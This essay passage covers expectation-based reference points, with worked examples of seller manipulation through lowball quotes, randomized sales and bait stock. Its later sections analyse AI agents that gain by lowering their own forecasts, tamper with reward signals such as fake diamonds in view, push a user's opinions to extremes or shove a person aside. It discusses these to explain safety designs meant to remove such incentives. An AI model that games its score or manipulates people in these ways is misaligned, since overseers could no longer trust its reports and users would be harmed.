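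People may also overestimate how disappointed they will be. Golub and colleagues suggest that people who think about a bad grade imagine the moment they get it, when expectations matter most, and overlook the following hours and days, when expectations matter little. People who make this mistake will give up too much to avoid disappointment, whether by dreading an exam result for a week or by leaving a good school off their list.

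## Whether others can profit from setting an agent's expectations

People rarely form their expectations alone. Employers announce bonuses, shops advertise sales and salespeople quote prices. If expectations serve as reference points, anyone who can change what a person expects can also change what that person chooses, and might do so for profit.

### Quoting a low price and then raising it

Kőszegi and Rabin mention car dealers who use a trick called "throwing a lowball". The dealer promises a very low price, waits until the customer is used to the idea of owning the car, and then tries to raise the price. If the car is worth v to the customer and the dealer first quoted q, the most the customer will now pay is

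v + qη(λ − 1)/(1 + ηλ)

With η = 1 and λ = 3, the most a customer will pay is the value of the car plus half the quoted price. A customer who values the car at $20,000 and came to expect to buy it for $16,000 will pay up to $28,000. If the dealer had asked for $28,000 from the start, the customer would have planned not to buy and kept to that plan.

The quote has two opposite effects on what the customer will pay. It attaches the customer to the car, so leaving without it would be a loss, but it also makes any higher price feel like a loss of money. A quote of $10,000 creates the same attachment as one of $16,000, but the final price looks worse against it, so a customer given the lower quote will pay only up to $25,000. Kőszegi and Rabin note that the tactic can backfire if the final price looks too bad next to the quote.

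All of this depends on the customer believing the dealer. A customer who knows that the price will rise to $28,000 never expects to get the car, so a warning is enough to protect them.

### Sales that make a customer pay too much

Warning shoppers does not protect them from the pricing strategy in Heidhues and Kőszegi's *Regular prices and sales* (2014). In their model, a monopolist announces how often it will charge each price. The shopper fully understands this, forms a plan, then sees the day's price and decides whether to buy. A monopolist that always charged the same price could get no more than the product's value, because at a known price the shopper's preferred personal equilibrium (PPE) is to buy only if the product is worth the price.

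Suppose the product is worth $100 to a shopper with the same preferences as the earlier shoe shopper (η = 1 and λ = 3). The shop charges $45 on 20 percent of days and $125 on the rest, for an average price of $109.

The shopper would be best off never buying, but cannot expect to do that. Someone who expected not to buy and then saw the price of $45 would, by buying, get 55 in consumption utility, 100 from the unexpected product and −135 from the unexpected expense. The total is 20, so they would buy.

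Since the shopper will certainly buy on sale days, they expect to own the product with a chance of at least 20 percent. They can still plan to refuse the regular price, but then they will be in suspense about whether they will get the product. Buying at both prices removes this suspense:

| Plan | Consumption utility | Gain–loss utility | Total | Can the shopper expect to follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
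| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Buy only on sale | 11 | −46.4 | −35.4 | Yes |
| Always buy | −9 | −25.6 | −34.6 | Yes |

The shopper therefore always buys, and on average pays $9 more than the product is worth. This is the same trap as in the free shoes example, except that the seller sets it on purpose. The seller could even profit from a product that costs $105 to make and is worth only $100 to anyone.

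Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that, rather than one sale price, the most profitable scheme uses many, each with a small chance, and a single regular price well above the product's value. With the same η and λ, the sale prices run from $50 to about $81. Together they make any plan not to buy unravel, just as the range of shoe prices did. The regular price stays fixed because uncertainty about it would make the shopper less willing to pay it. For any loss-averse shopper of this kind, the best scheme brings in more on average than the product is worth, and the shopper would be better off never buying.

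Supermarket prices roughly fit this pattern. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite studies in which regular prices changed about once a year, most temporary changes were cuts, and temporary prices averaged 22 percent below the regular price. But shops also hold sales to attract bargain hunters while charging everyone else more, and Heidhues and Kőszegi knew of no compelling evidence on how much their explanation matters. In their model, the seller makes more profit at the regular price than during sales, whereas theories based on bargain hunters predict the opposite, but they knew of no systematic data on this.

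### What the seller needs

The seller must be able to commit to holding sales. Once the shopper expects to buy, the seller would rather charge the regular price every day, and a shopper who foresaw this would not become attached. A shop might solve this problem by building a reputation over many years.

The scheme also needs market power. If two shops announce their prices before the shopper decides which one to visit, the shopper avoids the manipulative one. Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that both shops then charge a fixed price equal to their cost. Prices must also be easy to see. If the trouble of finding out the day's price (more than $50 worth in the example) outweighs the temptation of the lowest price, the shopper can plan to stay at home and will do so. The scheme is therefore more plausible in a supermarket, where people walk past the product anyway, than in a shop that sells only one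 thing.

The seller must also know roughly how much the product is worth to the shopper. A shopper who values it at $300 is glad to have a shop that charges $45 or $125.

Finally, the result depends on the form of loss aversion. Freeman (2013), in *Revealed Preference Foundations of Expectations-Based Reference-Dependence*, replaces Kőszegi and Rabin's formula with a version of Gul's disappointment aversion and finds that the shopper never plans to buy at every price when the average price is above the product's value. So evidence that people dislike disappointment isn't enough to show that sales can exploit them this way.

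### Bargains that run out

A shop can create the same uncertainty by limiting its stock. *Selling Substitute Goods to Loss-Averse Consumers* (Rosato, 2016) studies a shop that advertises a very cheap product, runs out of it, and sells a similar one at a high price to the customers who come too late.

In dollar terms, his example could be a shop with two televisions. The better one is worth $300 to every customer and costs the shop $180, and the other is worth $200 and costs $100. If the shop has to keep enough of both in stock, it makes the most by selling only the better one at $300, a profit of $120 per customer. It could instead offer the better television for $150, announce truthfully that only a quarter of customers will get one, and charge $300 for the other.

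With η = 1 and λ = 3, customers cannot plan to ignore the bargain. At $150 they are indifferent, and Rosato assumes that indifferent customers buy. Because they then have some hope of taking home a television, they also buy the inferior one if the bargain is gone. On average, they pay $262.50 for televisions worth $225. The shop loses $30 on every bargain but makes $142.50 per customer overall.

In Rosato's model, the better of two televisions can be the better bait, even though customers would normally pay more for it. The more customers value the television they might have had, the more the shop can charge them for the substitute, because they will pay more to avoid going home with nothing.

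American rules on bait advertising allow shops to advertise products in short supply if they clearly disclose the shortage. Disclosure protects customers who would otherwise make the trip believing they were certain to get the bargain. But the customers in Rosato's model know their exact chances of getting it, and they are still worse off than if they could have planned to buy nothing.

Rosato cites studies in which 30 to 80 percent of shoppers were willing to buy a substitute when a product was out of stock. They were more willing if the missing product had been on sale or if the seller had announced limited quantities, and more likely to leave without buying anything if the shortage surprised them. This fits the model, but shoppers may also buy a substitute because they still need the product, as someone who goes out to buy a television usually does when the cheapest has sold out.

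Ray, Camerer and Shum (2015), in *Loss Aversion in Post-Sale Purchases of Consumer Products and Their Substitutes*, studied how purchases of substitutes changed at an online hardware retailer after a sale ended. Stockpiling during the sale cannot easily explain such changes. They found evidence of loss aversion, which was stronger among less experienced customers. If a scheme works even on customers who foresee everything, experience should not protect them unless it also makes them less loss-averse. So some of the effect may come from customers who had not expected the sale to end.

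### Which choices the theory allows

Freeman points out that in the sales example, the PPE would be never to buy if the shopper could only choose between buying at every price and buying at none. Adding a third plan, to buy only on sale, makes the shopper always buy. The shopper does not follow the third plan, but its availability makes it impossible to expect not to buy. Ordinary rational choice rules this out, because adding an option the agent does not choose should not change its choice.

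Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *The Revealed Preference Implications of Reference Dependent Preferences*, asked what the theory implies for an observer who sees only choices, not expectations. They showed that, when the options are riskless, personal equilibrium (PE) allows exactly the choices of an agent that can compare any two options and may pick any option that no other beats. The agent's comparisons need not be transitive.

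The proof takes "x is at least as good as y" to mean that an agent that expected x would not switch to y. An option is then a PE if it is at least as good, in this sense, as everything else on the menu. Conversely, for any such set of comparisons, there are reference-dependent preferences that produce it. Gul and Pesendorfer show that these preferences can even take Kőszegi and Rabin's form, provided the researcher can choose what counts as a separate dimension of gain and loss. Intransitive preferences can therefore explain this kind of data as well as a theory of expectations can.

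PPE makes sharper predictions. Freeman (2016), in *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices*, proves that an agent's choices fit PPE if and only if they satisfy three conditions:

- **Expansion:** An option that the agent chooses from each of two menus is also one that it chooses from the combined menu.
- **Weak WARP:** In its simplest form, if the agent chooses only x when x and y are the only options, and also chooses x from a large menu that includes y, it does not choose y from any menu in between.
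- **Restricted Transitivity:** Sometimes an agent chooses x over y as a pair but y from a larger menu. This suggests that it prefers to expect x, but that something on the larger menu would tempt it away. Preferences revealed in this way must be transitive wherever the agent could expect either option.

Expansion rules out a well-documented effect in which people choose A over B and A over C, but choose B from all three because C makes B look good.

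Choices between lotteries allow further tests. Suppose an agent has a 99 percent chance of getting p whatever it does, and chooses what it gets the other 1 percent of the time. Its expectations are then almost fixed at p. If it consistently picks q over p for that 1 percent, even when the options change slightly, it would switch to q after coming to expect p, so the theory predicts that it never chooses p when q is available. *Expectations-Based Reference-Dependence and Choice Under Risk* (Freeman, 2019) gives the published version of these conditions. The theory is therefore testable, and Gul and Pesendorfer's result applies only to its weaker form and to choices without risk.

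### From a cycle to a money pump

Philosophers and economists often argue that intransitive preferences are irrational because they expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off for sure. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap until it is back to its original option with less money.

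An agent that follows its PPE can have such a cycle. In an example that Freeman credits to Rabin, the options are:

- A: a certain $1,000
- B: a coin toss for $0 or $2,900
- C: a 50 percent chance of $0, a 25 percent chance of $2,000 and a 25 percent chance of $4,100

With η = 1 and λ = 3, their utilities are:

| What the agent expects | Gets A | Gets B | Gets C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 900 | 1,050 |
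| B | −1,350 | 0 | −75 |
| C | −1,575 | −450 | −262.5 |

Between A and B, the agent could expect either, and it chooses A because 1,000 is more than 0. Between B and C, it could also expect either, and it chooses B. Between A and C, it would like to expect A, but it would then switch to C for 1,050, so it can only expect C, and it chooses C.

Suppose the agent owns C. A trader tells the agent well in advance that it will be able to pay $10 to swap C for B, and the agent plans to accept. After the swap, the trader announces a chance to swap B for A, and later a chance to swap A for C, each for $10. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with C and $30 less than it started with. The margins in the table are large enough that the $10 fees don't change any of the agent's choices.

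The pump requires the agent to have time to adjust to each offer without suspecting that another will follow. If every offer came as a complete surprise, the agent would swap A for C but refuse to swap again once it expected C. In *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, Munro and Sugden (2001) build a theory that rules out such cycles for agents whose reference points move after every trade. Freeman proves that Kőszegi and Rabin's agents satisfy a similar condition if their gain–loss function consists of two straight lines. A chain of surprise swaps can't return such an agent to its original option with less money, because it would still prefer the original option without the fees. He also shows that some other versions of the theory violate the condition.

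The pump also fails if the agent foresees the whole series. It then judges every result against the same expectation, and for any fixed expectation it has an ordinary utility function. So it will not make three swaps to end up with C minus $30 when it could have kept C. In the example, its best credible plan is to pay $10 for B and then stop. It refuses to swap B for A because it knows it would then swap A for C.

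Intransitive choices alone do not show that such an agent is incoherent, because "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" are different prospects for it. It cannot hold the same expectations in both cases. The money pump, like the lowball offer, works because the agent has false beliefs about what will happen next.

### Where the defences fail

The shop with sales is harder to defend against because its customers have no false beliefs. A shopper who visits once may be lucky and pay $45, so a single visit is not a money pump. But someone who makes 100 such purchases and judges each one separately has a more than 99 percent chance of paying more in total than the products are worth. Foreseeing all 100 purchases does not help if each one would trap the shopper separately.

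When outcomes are certain, an agent with linear gain-loss utility that follows its PPE chooses as if it had no reference point, so nobody can exploit its expectations. But the agent does not control whether outcomes are certain. The seller in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model faces no uncertainty about costs or demand, and randomizes its prices only because doing so is profitable.

The agent can also defend itself by selecting the best PE, but this doesn't help when the best plan is not credible, as in the shop with sales. Selecting the best PE also contributes to the cycle, which appears only when the agent always does so, because the plan it would most like to expect is sometimes one it would not carry out. If the agent could follow any PE, it might choose either A or B when offered A and B, and either B or C when offered B and C, so there would be no strict cycle.

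Commitment solves the problem of sales. A shopper who could rule out buying before forming any expectations would get 0 instead of −34.6. However, commitment is therefore worth up to $34.60 to the shopper, and whoever can provide it may charge for it. A seller could open a manipulative shop and then charge people for a guarantee that it won't sell to them.

An agent that commits early can also be exploited. Its choices under choice-acclimating personal equilibrium (CPE) are transitive, so nobody can lead it through a cycle of trades. But with η = 1 and λ = 3, a free 10 percent chance of $100 is worth −$8 to it. Anyone who can enter the agent in such a raffle without asking can offer to withdraw the ticket for $7, and the agent will accept if it has not yet started to expect that it might win. It loses $7 for certain each time, though this is closer to extortion than to a money pump because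 the agent would have refused the ticket if it could.

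## An artificial agent scored against its own forecast

The designers of an artificial agent choose whether its score depends on what it expected, whereas a shop that wants to exploit a customer's expectations has to take the customer's feelings as they are. To encourage improvement, the designers might reward the agent for beating its own forecast. The agent could then raise its score without doing any better, by lowering its forecast. Whether it gains from this depends on who sets the forecast and whether the agent gets credit for changing it.

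### One choice under three designs

As an illustration, suppose an agent can take 4 points for certain or a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 11, which averages 5.5. It also has a forecast V of its average result. If x is the result, its score is

x + (x − V) when x is at least V
x − 3(V − x) when x is below V

These are the familiar weights η = 1 and λ = 3, with the average as the reference point, as in Bell's theory.

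In the held-fixed design, the agent treats V as given while it chooses:

| Forecast | Score for the certain 4 | Average score for the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 11 | Gamble |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Certain 4 |
| 5.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Gamble |

The agent takes the certain 4 when its forecast V is between 3 and 5. Otherwise it gambles and averages 5.5. Forecasts of 4 and 5.5 therefore both match the agent's average payoff, as in a personal equilibrium (PE). A forecast of 0 does not, because it leads the agent to gamble.

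In the credited design, the forecast is always accurate, and the agent takes into account that its choice will change the forecast. The certain option would score 4 and the gamble would score 0, so the agent takes the certain option, as in a choice-acclimating personal equilibrium (CPE). By doing so, it gives up 1.5 points on average.

In the free design, the agent can report any forecast between the worst and best possible results. A lower forecast raises its score whatever it does, so it forecasts 0, gambles, and scores 11 on average, although its mean result is 5.5. An agent that chooses its beliefs and gets no pleasure from anticipation is pessimistic in the same way.

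The free agent picks the option with the better average result but makes a useless forecast, while the credited agent forecasts perfectly but picks the worse option. Designers would have to check the accuracy of forecasts to catch the first problem and the results to catch the second.

If gains and losses have equal weight, the score is 2x − V. With V held fixed, the gamble beats the certain 4 by 3 points for every V, so 5.5 is the only self-confirming forecast. The credited agent compares 4 with 5.5 and also gambles. Both agents now choose the better option and forecast it correctly, but the free agent still forecasts 0 and scores 11. The distorted choices in this example therefore come from loss aversion.

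### Charging the agent for inaccuracy

An obvious remedy for the free design is to subtract a penalty of k(V − mean)², where the mean is the true average of the option the agent chooses. If k is large enough for the best forecast to be above zero, an agent that takes the certain 4 does best to forecast

4 − 1/(2k)

and an agent that gambles does best to forecast

5.5 − 1/k

The agent considers both options and picks the one with the higher score after the penalty:

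| k | Choice | Forecast | True mean | Average score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gamble | 0 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 0.1 | Gamble | 0 | 5.5 | 7.98 |
| 0.2 | Certain 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.25 |
| 1 | Certain 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 10 | Certain 4 | 3.95 | 4 | 4.03 |

Once the forecast is above zero, doubling k halves the bias, but no value of k removes it. If the agent takes the certain 4 but forecasts 4 − b, it gains b points and loses kb² to the penalty. Whatever the value of k, the gain is larger than the penalty when b is small enough. Brunnermeier and Parker's bettor gains from a little optimism for the same reason.

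Once k exceeds 0.1875, the penalty also makes the agent stop gambling and take the certain 4. A heavy penalty makes the forecast nearly accurate, but the agent still gets credit for changing it. This is the same as the credited design, including its excessive caution.

In practice, designers see results, not true means. If they penalize each result by k(V − x)², the best forecast for each option stays the same, but the gamble now carries an added penalty because its result varies. The agent then switches to the certain 4 when k is only about 0.07. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on rewarding accurate forecasts assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. That assumption fails here because the agent chooses the option whose result it forecasts.

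### Baselines and reference points in training

Real training methods often compare an agent's results with a forecast. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, policy-gradient methods make actions more likely if they led to high rewards. These methods usually subtract a baseline from the reward, often a forecast of the reward in that situation, so an action becomes more likely only if it did better than the baseline. This makes learning less noisy without changing its average direction. In the example, subtracting V from each option's average leaves the gamble ahead by 1.5, whatever V is.

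A separate part of training usually makes the forecast accurate, and the agent is not rewarded for lowering it. This corresponds to the held-fixed design with equal weights, which causes no problems.

A method for training language models comes closer to the economists' theories. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from outputs that people have labelled desirable or undesirable. It gives an output y to a prompt x an implied reward of

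r = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

where π is the probability that the model now produces this output and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model. The reference point z₀ is the average implied reward over everything the model might say in reply, so it depends on the model's own behaviour. The method then values outputs as follows:

λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable output
λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable output

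Here σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, β sets how quickly it flattens, and the two λs are weights.

z₀ changes as the model changes, but the training procedure treats it as a constant when updating the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues do this to make training more stable, not to remove an incentive. If training accounted for the model's effect on z₀, desirable examples would push the model to lower z₀ and undesirable ones to raise it, because z₀ has opposite signs in the two formulas.

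The reference point still affects what the model learns. If the model makes a desirable output more likely in a crude way that also raises the reward of its other outputs, z₀ rises and cancels the improvement, so the model has to learn what specifically makes the output desirable. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed z₀, one model's score fell from 53.5 to 49.5 on a test of mathematical reasoning and from 52.6 to 49.0 on a set of difficult general tasks.

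Ethayarajh and colleagues draw the parallel with prospect theory themselves and extend it to older methods. They prove that PPO-Clip, a popular policy-gradient method, belongs to the same family of "human-aware" losses. They don't compare KTO with personal equilibrium, and that comparison is only partly right. The expectation in KTO belongs to an imagined human judge who compares each output with the alternatives, and the model never outputs a forecast. KTO also isn't loss-averse by default, since it gives desirable and undesirable outputs a weight of 1 each. After adjusting for unequal numbers of examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving desirable outputs between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of undesirable ones. The use of KTO is therefore not evidence that language models fall into the same traps as loss-averse shoppers. The method remains in use, and *MR-Align* (2025),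 for example, draws on it to make reasoning models more factual.

The simulated people in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) more closely match the held-fixed design. They play games against AI agents and have prospect-theory preferences, with losses weighted 2.25 times as much as gains. In one version, their reference point comes from the payoffs they have learned to expect, which the paper calls a model of rational expectations. Those who learn by experience estimate the value of each action in the ordinary way, and loss aversion affects only their choices. They therefore have no incentive to lower their expectations to make results look better.

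### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar distinction between holding something fixed and getting credit for changing it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

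Let θ stand for a predictive model and D(θ) for the data that result from using it. The loss ℓ measures the model's errors. A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it produces:

θ_PS minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that it would itself produce:

θ_PO minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ)

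In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the chance of an event depends partly on the prediction. For one group of cases, a model with parameter θ predicts a chance of ½ + θ, and the true chance is ½ + μ + εθ, where ε measures how strongly predictions influence outcomes. For the other group, the terms added to ½ are subtracted instead. With squared errors, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

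With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the results are:

| Model | Predicted chance | True chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The optimal model forecasts too high a probability because the higher forecast makes the event more likely and therefore easier to predict. This improves its score by more than the 5 points of inaccuracy reduce it. An agent that gets credit for its influence can gain by raising a forecast as well as by lowering one.

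The stable model resembles a personal equilibrium (PE), and the optimal one resembles a CPE. The stability test holds the data fixed and PE holds the expectation fixed, while optimality and CPE let these change with the choice. The resemblance is only in form, because the tests hold different things fixed and performative prediction involves no gains or losses relative to a reference point. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor is stable if the data it produces cannot refute its optimality. That would also describe the shopper who expects to buy overpriced shoes and does.

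In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study a forecaster who reports probabilities under a rule that normally rewards accuracy. They show that the stable forecasts are exactly the honest ones, meaning those that match the forecaster's beliefs once the forecast is public. If there are several, the one that training reaches depends on accidents such as where training started. They think leaving the outcome to such accidents could be safer than letting an AI choose among the stable forecasts to maximize its score.

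### Which design ordinary training produces

The simplest way to deal with shifting data is to retrain the model on the data the last version produced. In the example above, this sets the new θ to 0.1 plus a quarter of the old one. Starting from zero, θ goes to 0.1, then 0.125, then 0.131, and settles at the stable value of 0.133. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is well behaved and the data do not change too much when the model changes. If any of their conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

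*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to a much wider class of methods. It proves that an algorithm converges to stability whenever it has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average loss becomes no worse than that of the best single model on the data the algorithm saw. This comparison does not account for the different data that another model would have produced.

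This is reassuring for anyone who fears that ordinary training will teach a forecaster to manipulate outcomes, but stable models can perform badly. The later review *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that an optimal model never has a higher loss than a stable one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the gap in loss can be arbitrarily large, using an example in which the stable model takes no account of how strongly predictions influence the data.

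Developers therefore have a reason to restore the credit a model gets for its effect on the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews methods that do so, including performative gradient descent, which estimates how a change in the model would change the data and adjusts the model accordingly. It often outperforms methods that aim for stability. This is an improvement if the only goal is a low loss, but it may not be if people rely on the forecasts, since the model that predicted 70 percent had the lower loss and the wrong probability.

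### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

For more complicated systems, it helps to have a general way of finding out whether an agent can gain by influencing something. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. One kind of node stands for the agent's decision, another for its utility, and the rest for everything else. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

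E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

for some decision d, given what the agent knows when it decides. The left side is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under d while the agent's actual decision still determined everything else. A diagram allows such an incentive only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to X and from X to the utility.

Everitt and colleagues describe a system that chooses which posts to show a user and gets a reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may gain by making those opinions more extreme and predictable. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but the changes no longer affect the reward.

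The same test applies to the agent with a forecast, V. In the held-fixed design, no arrow runs from the agent's choice to V, so the agent has no incentive to control V. In the credited design, arrows run from the choice to V and from V to the score. The agent's best choice is the certain 4, which scores 4. If V alone changed to 5.5, as it would after a decision to gamble, the certain 4 would score −0.5. The agent therefore has a control incentive on its forecast. In the free design, the forecast is one of the agent's decisions.

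A control incentive does not always distort the agent's behavior. With equal weights, the credited agent still has a control incentive, because a higher forecast lowers its score, but the incentive is too weak to stop it from gambling. The diagrams show which effects are possible but not how large they are, so they are better at ruling out an incentive than at establishing that an agent will act on one.

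### Rewards that depend on the agent's own beliefs

An agent can also try to influence the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated agent that gets a reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. The agent can put fake diamonds in its own field of view, as if it had taped pictures to its camera. It then earns more by looking at the fakes than by moving real diamonds.

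In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed basing rewards on what the agent believes about the world rather than directly on what it sees. An agent that knows it has put up a picture of a diamond does not believe a diamond is there. But this seems only to move the problem, since the agent might now tamper with its beliefs, as Brunnermeier and Parker's optimists would like to.

The beliefs come from a predictive model, which may change as the agent learns. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's incentive to influence these changes depends on how it plans. In both cases they consider, the agent judges the future by its current model, so it gains nothing by planning to fool itself later. An agent that foresees how a new model would change its later actions may want to preserve the current one, because its later self might otherwise pursue something different. An agent that plans as if it would always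 use the current model has no reason to influence future versions.

In the gamble example, suppose an agent forecasts 4 today and will choose tomorrow between the gamble and the certain option. If its forecast rises to 5.5 overnight, it will gamble. Judged by today's forecast, however, the gamble is worth 3 and the certain option is worth 4, so an agent that foresees the change has a reason to stop its forecast from rising. An agent that ignores the change will let it happen.

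Neither result covers an agent scored against the forecast it holds when the outcome arrives. Such an agent can gain by lowering its forecast before then. The results also assume that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions, which is false if users read the forecast and respond to it. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may gain by reaching beliefs that the function misinterprets.

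### Taking away the credit

Designers can remove an agent's incentive to influence a variable without preventing the agent from affecting it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train agents on an objective that excludes any effects of their actions that pass through a chosen variable. They recommend this for "delicate" variables, such as a person's political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for.

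In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then doesn't increase the reward, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent notices and takes the short path.

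To use this method, designers have to decide what value the delicate variable would have taken by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy that they trust, using a rule for how the variable normally changes, or freezing it at its present value. If the delicate variable is the agent's forecast, the default determines what the agent does. With a default forecast of 4, it takes the certain 4, and with a default of 5.5, it gambles. Both forecasts are self-confirming, so designers who remove the credit still have to choose between them.

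The credit can also build up over time. Suppose an agent's forecast each day equals its result the day before. Today it forecasts 4 and can get either 4 or 6, and tomorrow it will get 4 whatever it does. With losses counting three times:

| Today's result | Today's score | Tomorrow's score | Total score | Total result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | −2 | 6 | 10 |

An agent that cares about its total score turns down two free points today to avoid raising its own forecast. If the weights were equal, taking the 6 would give it a total score of 10, so it would accept the extra points.

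*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that would remove this motive. It optimizes each step separately and uses an overseer's approval to encourage steps that will be useful later. The paper proves that such an agent has a control incentive on the current state and rewards but not on later ones, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has one on all of them. An agent trained this way would take the 6, unless the overseer's approval depended on tomorrow's score. But the method would not help with the free design, where the agent sets its forecast and collects its score in the same step.

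### Whether the behaviour goes away too

An agent without an incentive to change something may change it anyway. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated systems that recommend articles to users, who become more interested in whatever they see. Ordinary training favoured systems that made users more predictable. When systems got no credit for changing users' preferences, those preferences still changed, but more slowly, and the recommendations were not much less accurate. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed users the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if the variable is "stable", meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to harm it.

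A forecast is probably more stable than a user's tastes because each new result corrects it, but correction does not always return it to its earlier value. Suppose the agent in the held-fixed design starts with a forecast of 5.5 and gambles repeatedly, giving each new result a weight of 10 percent in its forecast. If the first gamble pays 0, the forecast falls to 4.95, which is below 5, so the agent switches to the certain 4. That option always pays 4, so the forecast settles there, and the agent never gambles again unless something makes it experiment. With a weight of 1 percent, the switch takes longer, but a bad enough run of luck will eventually cause it. The agent ends up with a lower forecast and worse results, although it never had any incentive to lower its forecast.

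Developers can also accidentally restore the credit for lowering a forecast when they choose which agents to keep. Suppose two agents both gamble, and neither gets credit for changing its forecast. One forecasts 5.5 and scores 0 on average. The other forecasts 2.5 because of an error in its training, and scores 6 on average. A developer who keeps the agent with the higher score will keep the one with the worse forecast, and repeating this over many generations will favour pessimism just as rewarding it directly would.

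The incentive in the recommendation experiment arose in much the same way, because the training procedure periodically replaced the worst-scoring systems with copies of the best. Farquhar and colleagues therefore changed the score that decided which systems to copy. For the two gambling agents, a simpler remedy is to ignore their forecasts and compare only their results, which average 5.5 for both.

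## Aspiration-based AI designs and honest forecasts

An agent that isn't trying to maximize anything has no reason to lower its forecast. SatisfIA, a research project that grew out of work by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs such agents, which aim for a set aspiration level instead of the maximum. The purpose is safety, because an AI that maximizes a badly chosen objective may take extreme actions to get a little more of it.

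### Passing a target forward through time

In the simplest version, a user names a number, and the agent has to make the average total of some quantity equal to it. The quantity could be apples bought or degrees of warming, and more of it is not necessarily better.

The agent has a model of the world that predicts the consequences of its actions. Working backward from the end of the task, it calculates the lowest and highest average totals it could still achieve from each situation s, V_min(s) and V_max(s). It calculates a similar range for each action. It then repeats these steps:

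1. For each action, it takes the current target, or the nearest value in that action's range if the target lies outside it.
2. It picks one action whose value is at or below the target and one whose value is at or above it, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
3. It acts, sees the new situation s′, and sets its new target to V_min(s′) + f[V_max(s′) − V_min(s′)], where f is the relative position of the chosen action's value within that action's range.

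In the project's example, a household robot can walk to a market, take a bus that arrives in time with a chance of two thirds, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Suppose its target is 2.5 apples:

| Action | Range of average totals | Value the agent would aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

For the bus, 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so on reaching the market the robot aims for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It does this by buying six apples with a chance of one quarter. Two thirds of 3.75 is 2.5. The robot could also walk to the market and buy three apples with a chance of five sixths, and stay at home otherwise.

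SatisfIA proves that the average total equals the target if the model is correct and the target lies within the initial feasible range. The proof works backward from the end of the task. Choosing between two actions with the right probabilities preserves the average, and so does moving the target to the same relative position in each new range.

If an agent updates its target by subtracting what it has already received, it can be left with a target it cannot reach. Suppose an agent aims for 10 and its first step is equally likely to bring 15 or 1. After 15, it would need −5 more, which may be impossible. If it ends with 15 in that case and 10 in the other, its average is 12.5 instead of 10.

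The guarantee doesn't make the agent safe, because an agent could meet its target by tossing a weighted coin at the start and then either maximizing or minimizing throughout. If asked to restore the pre-industrial climate, it might randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The design is still useful because many different plans meet the same target, so designers can choose among them by other criteria, such as how much the total varies or how far the agent departs from normal behaviour.

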